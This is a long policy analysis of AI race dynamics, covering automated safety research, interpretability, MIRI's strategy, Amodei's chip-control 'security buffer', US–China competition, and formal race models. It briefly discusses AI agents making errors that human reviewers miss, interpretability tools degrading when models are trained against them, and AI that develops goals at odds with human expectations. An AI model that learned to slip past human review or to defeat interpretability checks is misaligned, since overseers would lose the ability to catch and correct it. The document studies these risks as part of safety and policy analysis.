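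Errors in safety research done by AI agents may be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, it is 10%. In most sciences later work corrects such mistakes, but here a company might deploy the system before that happens.

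Automated research therefore seems most likely to make known safety measures cheaper and better. It may help much less with determining whether the next system is safe, which a company in a race needs to know before it decides whether to stop.

### Whether interpretability feeds the race

Safety research may also make AI more useful and so speed up the race. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability with the space race, in which landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Researchers who look inside a model to check its safety may notice where it is inefficient, and companies can use these findings to build stronger models. The post makes the same criticism of training models to obey, because ChatGPT could not have gained 100 million users so quickly if it had been unhelpful.

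Some evidence supports this objection. The developers of Hyena, an efficient type of model, used interpretability benchmarks to guide its design. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* looked at similar work and concluded that it probably would not bring powerful AI much closer, but its author became more worried about publishing interpretability research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", and told competitors who disliked this to invest in it too.

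In a 2023 discussion, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one commenter replied that the research's supposed boost to capabilities "isn't borne out empirically". That argument is probably weaker now. In 2026, *Intentional Design* described a plan by Goodfire, an interpretability company, to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data and change it during training. If this long-term plan succeeds, the same tools could make models both safer and more capable. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the concern that training a model against an interpretability tool eventually makes the tool less reliable. Amodei gave the same reason for keeping the scan separate from training.

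A better reply is that safety research can be worth doing even if it speeds up AI somewhat. In the earlier example, the company's frontier rose by 3 points a month and its safety range by 1, so the frontier left the range in month 6. If interpretability research adds 1 point a month to the range and half a point to the frontier, the frontier leaves the range in month 8 instead. The research delays this whenever it adds more to the range than to the frontier.

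But developers may use the research differently. A rival in the same position that uses it only to build better products would speed up its frontier by half a point without extending its range, and would leave the range before month 5. This is another reason to develop safe methods that take few extra resources. Competitors will adopt whatever helps them build better products, but they may ignore the safety benefits if those require extra resources.

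### If alignment is too hard to solve in time

MIRI agrees that control is a technical problem but concludes that the best response is political. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build AI smarter than humans as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed".

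In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication higher priorities than research, and its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. It still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

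By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and supported only a little alignment research of its own. Its governance team has drafted the kind of agreement it wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. In May 2026, MIRI still called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI 2026).

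MIRI sees the difficulty of alignment as the main source of danger, but thinks extra effort does more good in politics. This conclusion depends heavily on how hard alignment is. In the comments on MIRI's strategy update, one defender of its approach admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers could solve alignment in time.

Another commenter thought MIRI was too confident that they could not. The commenter counted perhaps 10 to 20 people who had tried to develop original approaches, many of whom shared similar assumptions. A problem can look hopeless until someone abandons a mistaken idea, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it. Bowkis and colleagues use the same example to show how long a whole field can be wrong. Sudden progress in alignment is possible, but relying on it would be risky.

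One member of MIRI's staff also disagreed with the change of strategy. She thought MIRI was better placed to contribute through research in the medium to long term, and that regulators and AI companies lacked strong technical arguments about the risks. She wanted more of the research to support safety standards, including work on how to regulate AI using reliable measurements.

Technical knowledge would still be necessary even under MIRI's proposed halt, because MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand the problem far better and can keep advanced AI away from malicious or careless actors. Soares and Yudkowsky think humans should not attempt alignment at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces.

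## The case for keeping a lead and spending it on safety

MIRI's halt would need every country that could build superintelligence to take part. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, does not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. But he thinks safety research needs more time than a close race allows. He therefore proposes that democracies get well ahead of China and spend part of their lead on making AI safe. In the game between two countries, the country that held back while its rival raced got the worst result. A country far enough ahead could hold back for a while without losing.

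### The security buffer

In April 2025 Amodei called this spare time a "security buffer". The argument for it needs five things to be true:

1. If the United States and China reach powerful AI together, neither will slow down.
2. Controls on chip exports can give democracies a lead of one or two years.
3. That is long enough to make a real difference to interpretability.
4. Democracies can spend part of the lead and still stay ahead.
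5. Their own companies will not use up the time by racing one another.

A tie between America and China is dangerous because both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. Amodei thinks a tie would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". In Schneider's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025), a ChinaTalk podcast episode, he agrees with opponents of American safety laws that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down.

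A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei wants as much of the lead as possible to come from restricting China's supply of chips. To show how much researchers can achieve in a year, he points to the year before his April essay, when they learned to trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it.

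In his example, America has a two-year lead and spends six months of it making its own systems safe, while a single law binds all American companies. He told Schneider that the plan "may be futile" but was his best guess.

### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He argued that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, but that America could "cash in" part of a two-year lead for extra alignment work. He was especially worried that weak security at American companies could let China take the lead through theft.

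Amodei first argued for a lead on other grounds. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Later that month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to American ones on some tasks. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls more important. If China got millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might use it to take a commanding military lead. If China did not get them, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. The essay did not propose using any of the lead for safety, an idea he raised later in the February interview and the April essay.

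Amodei repeated the idea of spending a lead on safety in early 2026, but complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and modest regulation. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a coalition of democracies share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. He also called for compulsory safety tests, but no longer mentioned spending the lead. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

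### How long the lead is

Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought tighter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Independent measurements support its estimate of the current lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

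In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

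Neither estimate measures the whole gap between the United States and China, because some open models are American and some of China's best models are closed. In spring 2026 this made little difference, because the open Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's index than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. But Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would make open models a less reliable guide to China's capabilities. Both estimates also leave out systems that companies use only internally.

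AISI's figure covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The figure also does not show whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Later results suggest they did not catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American test found a large gap in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks.

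The estimated lead also depends on how it is measured. Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was five to eight months behind, depending on which model it is matched with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's results and compare the curves.

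Benchmark scores give another estimate of the gap. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored about 8 points more. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Even this estimate could be too low, because *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

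All these figures measure past progress. A seven-month gap means Chinese models are about where American ones were seven months ago. How long they will take to reach the present American level depends on how fast they improve from now on, which is what chip controls are supposed to affect.

### What chip controls have done

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap is access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. In October 2022, the United States imposed its first broad controls, which limited chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which had slower connections, and developers found ways to train models on it anyway. The government banned the H800 in 2023 but still allowed the H20, a chip better suited to running models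 than to training them.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion in total. Amodei argued that export controls were not designed to stop purchases of that size. He expected powerful AI to require millions of chips, and thought China would struggle to hide trade worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

China cannot yet make up the difference itself. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Next Web (2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

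The lead in capability is much smaller than these figures might suggest. Amodei judged that DeepSeek's model matched American models seven to ten months older, and in 2026, after more than three years of controls, the gap was still a matter of months rather than one or two years. Executives at Chinese AI companies complain about a shortage of chips, so the gap might have been even smaller without the controls.

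Anthropic blames loopholes in American chip controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because American law controls the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

This explanation is reasonable, but it changes the argument's premise. Existing controls have not given democracies the lead they need, so the argument now depends on much stricter controls, and the government has loosened the existing ones. Phenomenal World (2025) described how Washington's consensus on chips was breaking down by October 2025. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of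 the revenue. Amodei had wanted to ban even the H20. By his reasoning, the number of chips matters most, since tens of thousands would leave China far short of the millions he thinks powerful AI requires. In June 2026 Amodei supported two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would tighten the controls again.

Nvidia objects that restrictions create more customers for Huawei and so help China build its own chip industry. Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He considers this almost irrelevant because he expects the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI takes longer than he expects, Nvidia's objection becomes much stronger.

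### Copying and theft

China can also catch up by distillation, training its models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers, which lets them reproduce much of a model's ability for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut. Distillation may copy some abilities less well than others. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at developing attacks.

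Keeping a model private while working on safety also prevents rivals from distilling it, but it doesn't prevent them from stealing the weights, the numbers that training produces, which would give them the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that companies could not stop a determined state from stealing a model, which is a serious problem for the buffer. During a pause, the most capable model in the world might sit on a company's servers for months, and a thief less careful than the company could start using it immediately.

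Anyone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model at scale and to build its successor, so export controls would limit the damage. Amodei wants to require companies to protect their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against the most capable attackers. These measures seem essential to his plan, because one theft could wipe out a lead that took years to build.

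### Twelve months of work and a five-month lead

Suppose America has a five-month lead in AI and stops advancing its capabilities to complete 12 months of safety work. If China keeps advancing at the pace America had before it stopped, it catches up after five months, with seven months of America's safety work still to do.

Amodei would spend only part of the lead. In his example, America spends six months of a 24-month lead, or a quarter. The table applies the same share to other leads.

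| Lead (months) | A quarter of the lead (months) | Share of the safety work done | Result of finishing all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 10% | China 7 months ahead |
| 7 | 1.75 | 15% | China 5 months ahead |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | A tie |
| 24 | 6 | 50% | America 12 months ahead |

If America leads by five months, a quarter of that lead gives it little more than five weeks for safety work. Even a quarter of a two-year lead is six months, enough for only half the work, although America could spend another six months finishing it and still be a year ahead.

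Chip controls could improve these figures by slowing China down. If China moves at half America's earlier speed, it takes ten months to cover five months of American progress. A lead of L months lasts L / r months, where r is China's speed as a fraction of America's speed before it stopped. A five-month lead therefore lasts 12 months if r is 5/12, or about 42%. The gap has not grown steadily since 2023, which suggests that Chinese companies have been improving about as fast as American ones. Anthropic expects computing power to matter more as AI takes over AI research, because the side with more chips can run more experiments. That could make the lead last longer, but it would also bring the dangerous systems sooner.

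Research can also reduce the lead needed. If seven of the 12 months of work do not require a pause, researchers can finish them beforehand, and a five-month lead is just enough for the rest. Some safety uses of a lead take much less time and don't require anyone to stop developing AI. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the jump in hacking ability, only to selected partners. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

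### Who would give up the lead

American companies are closer to one another in capability than they are to China. In Epoch's table for spring 2026, the best generally available models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within just over 3 points of one another, or less than three months of progress. A company that stopped alone for six months would fall behind its American rivals even if China were two years behind.

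Amodei compares slowing down against the market to stopping a freight train "with your toe". His plan therefore depends on law. In June 2026 he proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. This would remove much of the advantage of releasing an unsafe model, but a company could still use that model internally and start building the next one. A real pause would require the law to cover development too.

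Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors. Anthropic's stake in the policy is a good reason to rely on independent measurements of the lead, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The government might not want to give up the lead either. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish line. If so, officials may never feel that they can safely lose a few months. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, America's lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, and America uses it to deter attacks, win customers and shape the rules for AI. Each of these uses is a reason to keep the lead, which a pause for safety would shorten.

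A supporter could reply that a country could give up six months of a two-year lead and keep most of those benefits, while a country without a lead has nothing to give up. This is fair, but it shows only that a lead makes a pause easier. America would be more likely to pause if a law passed in advance specified which test results required a pause. Otherwise officials would have to decide whether to pause just when the lead seemed most valuable.

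### Whether the controls provoke the race

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about the misuse of AI came to focus on China. The United States began supporting its own companies' pursuit of AGI while trying to slow China down, including through the export controls of October 2022. Critics conclude that the controls intensified the race they were meant to help the United States win.

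Supporters of the buffer give China some reason for alarm. Amodei wrote that a temporary American lead might become "commanding and long-lasting". In June 2026 he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed him would have good reason to speed up, steal American models or threaten American data centres. The plan is hard to balance because a lead long enough to spend on safety may also frighten China.

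Amodei's main reply, in his interview with Schneider, is that the two countries are long-standing adversaries and will race by default. Anthropic adds that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. These programmes show that China wanted its own chip industry anyway, but they are weaker evidence that it would have pursued the most powerful AI as quickly without the controls.

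Amodei also insists that he wants to prevent military dominance, not to deny anyone the benefits of AI in science or medicine. His coalition would welcome any country that met its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese government of already practising. The coalition would also make staying outside it steadily less attractive. The Chinese government may see little difference between this offer and an attempt to contain China. How much harm this does depends on whether China was already racing, or would have been even without the controls.

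## The case that the international race is overstated

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work they draw on, writes that the story of a race between the two countries is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

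If the international race is overstated, a government can slow the race between its own companies by law, without first building a long lead over China.

### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to The New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

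The article is based largely on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor. Most of its evidence is public, including newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress and a company's written advice to the government. The article also draws on interviews and other outlets' reporting. The table gives some of its examples.

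| Who raised competition with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI, two military suppliers | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests |
| OpenAI, in its advice on Trump's AI plan | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |
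| Amodei | Tighter export controls |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls |

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that treating AI as a matter of both economic success and national security wins American companies government support. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice and used it to support every proposal. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China take the lead.

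Amodei and Nvidia cite the same rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies on chips, so agreeing that there is a race does very little to determine what to do about it. Still, the claim that there is a race can be true even if companies profit from it. Transformer accepts that some people who talk about the race are sincere, and its investigation is much better evidence of how Washington uses the idea of a race than of what China is doing.

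Politicians, like companies, promoted the idea of an international race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties said they wanted to beat China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). People worried about AI catastrophes also helped spread the idea. Some worked on the Biden administration's chip controls, and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which focuses on catastrophic risks, funded two of the research groups that influenced the administration. The foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

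### What China's government says and funds

China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer describes it as a plan to spread AI through the economy, boost growth and deal with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Communist Party's recommendations for that plan list embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines, as a future industry alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G, according to the Chinese state media report *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (ECNS, 2026). *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a government that wants AI at every level of the economy, in forms it can monitor and steer.

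Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by The New York Times. In 2025, the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. Comparisons of private investment leave out this money and so exaggerate America's advantage. Even so, the $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year, a small fraction of American private investment in 2025.

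China also does not appear to be concentrating its resources on AGI. A technology park near Beijing gives free computing power to companies working on many different products. Transformer considers pooling the country's computing power necessary for a serious state-led AGI project, and reports no concerted attempt by the government to do so. Zhipu, a Chinese company that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

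Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to it, doubts that making language models ever larger will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, namely efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines.

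This evidence suggests that in early 2026 China did not have a national programme to reach superintelligence first. But a secret programme would not appear in published plans, and low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for Chinese companies that have so little of it. They might choose differently if they had more chips.

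### Evidence that China is competing for the frontier

President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He has also said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. In September 2026, a senior official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

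Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu plans to fund its own attempt through a stock market listing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

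Chinese companies' results also count against the idea that China is content to follow. These companies have stayed within months of the best American models despite having far fewer chips, which would be very hard to do without trying to keep up.

China therefore seems to be trying hard to catch up, which is different from racing for a decisive strategic advantage. A country that mainly wants to catch up may be satisfied with equality. It can also learn from the leader's models, so its progress may slow when the leader slows down. But Mint reports that the people building and regulating China's best models do not intend to slow down while they are behind. If America paused, China would probably use the time to close the gap, whatever its reasons for developing AI.

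### Whether adoption matters more than the best model

Both Amodei's plan and the fear of a Chinese victory assume that the most capable model brings the most power. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) disagree in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the Stimson Center, a think tank. They think national power depends on putting AI to use in factories, transport and public services. In their view, a model close to the frontier is good enough for most industrial purposes, and using it widely brings larger gains than making it slightly better.

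By this measure, China may already be years ahead. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. Some of this machinery probably makes little use of recent AI models, but it shows that China can adopt new technology quickly.

If adoption decides the outcome, a country gains little by releasing a model three months earlier and may lose a lot if people don't trust the model. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. They want independent tests, open rules for how AI is used, and help for workers who may lose their jobs, because people who distrust AI will resist using it. Wider use would then offset some of the safety tax.

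Public trust may help companies sell AI, but it doesn't make the systems safe, and it gives the government less reason to be careful. In a survey, students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among threats to human survival, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hasty adoption could also lead people to hand over important decisions to AI systems before they understand them.

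People who oppose slowing down can also use the adoption argument. They say that if China is better at using AI, the United States must keep its one advantage, the most capable models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian calls this part of a "but China" bundle, a collection of Chinese strengths that Americans cite as reasons not to regulate. She argues that many of these claims rest on mistaking plans for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities.

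China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Klaassen and McDonald think it could build the world's largest data centres faster and more cheaply. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that extra power cannot replace missing chips. China also has not drawn home most of its AI researchers in America. In one study, 87 of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

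The adoption argument works best if AI resembles electricity or the steam engine, to which China's economic planners compare it. Those technologies transformed economies over decades, and many countries benefited. But a system that could rapidly improve itself might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage long before anyone else had benefited much from adopting weaker systems. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rush the next few models, but it is a poor guide to superintelligence.

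For now, some American officials also focus mainly on adoption. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI official, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology rather than China's. Rendall and colleagues see the loosening of chip controls as further evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing for AGI.

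### What domestic rules could do

If the pressure to cut corners comes mainly from other companies, a government can relieve much of it without a treaty. The government could require every company to fix a dangerous fault before release, so that no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by waiting.

Suppose new safety rules delay every American company by three months. The companies would stay in the same order, and the United States would lose less than half of a seven-month lead over China. Companies could agree on common tests themselves, but each would have to trust the others to honor the results when a valuable model failed. A law with penalties would make that trust easier.

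Domestic law cannot remove all the commercial pressure, because American companies also compete with Chinese companies for customers. Semafor reports that the Chinese companies' market share is growing as more people use their open models. The United States could apply its rules to foreign models sold to Americans, but buyers in Brazil or Indonesia could still choose a Chinese model that came out sooner. Rules that cost little to follow, or that make American models more attractive to cautious buyers, would reduce this problem.

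The greater obstacle may be political. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could slow down, none of them had a clear answer. She thinks American policy implies the answer is "the larger, the better". Worries about China's robots, electricity and engineers can make any lead look too small. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation unless people deal with the anxiety behind it.

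The United States could therefore adopt domestic rules even if it never reaches an agreement with China, but only if American politicians stop treating every delay as a victory for China. Better evidence about what China is doing could help with that.

### How belief in a race could start one

Governments may yet join the race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if this thinking takes hold.

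If Chinese officials respond to chip controls by spending heavily on their own chips and models, American officials can cite the spending as proof that China was racing all along, even though China may have started racing only because of the controls.

Some of this may already be happening. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American controls push China to look for leverage, perhaps over Taiwan. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that experts writing for a Cambridge University project also warn that talk of an arms race can be self-fulfilling.

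States might also start racing without any lobbying, because they come to understand what superintelligence could do. In November 2026 an article in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

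Leaders who accept that warning have a reason to seek an agreement, and within days Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But they also have a reason to fear being second. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If an American company's systems began improving themselves rapidly, Chinese leaders would see both the danger and the potential gain, and present evidence about their intentions would be of little use in predicting what they would do next.

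## What race models and expert estimates say about the weight of each

People who agree about who is racing can still disagree about how much danger the race adds and how much of that danger research could remove. Several formal models address this, and one AI safety researcher has put probabilities on the outcomes. Most of the numbers are assumptions, but they show what someone would have to believe to conclude that competition, or research, matters more.

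### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

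A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.2. The weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. If it let the stronger team win, it would get only 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so it would cut. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.6, where the weaker team gets 0.3 either way. If Δ is the stronger team's lead in capability,

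winner's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Dividing the lead of 0.3 by the enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. At full enmity, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the lead were 0.5, the winner could take every precaution, which is the reasoning behind Amodei's security buffer.

The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities when μ is 1.

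| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 67% | 42% |
| Five | 83% | 67% |

Research enters this model through μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with how far precautions set a team back. Halving that setback has the same effect as doubling μ. When teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk depends only on μ / e, where e is enmity, so halving the setback lowers the risk exactly as much as halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, and saw more hope in building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

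Sharing the prize also reduces enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider a promise by every developer to give a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) / (1 − τd), where d measures how much the developers dislike the donations, on the same scale as enmity. If τ is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the factor is about 0.56. In the example above, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, below the lead of 0.3, so the winner takes full precautions.

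The model cannot show whether competition matters more than research, because it assumes that a team choosing full safety never causes a disaster. Under this assumption, a developer with no rivals would be perfectly safe. MIRI objects that nobody yet knows how to take the precautions that full safety would require.

### Gan's model of racing companies

In a newer model, safety knowledge takes time to acquire. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Each company uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

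The danger at any moment, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would happen if none had happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system that capable in use, which builds up every month. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger system that nobody understands yet, which builds up with every gain in capability.

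S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. Gan assumes that each month of safety research adds 0.086 to S. A year of research adds about 1.03, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If H is the total danger over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

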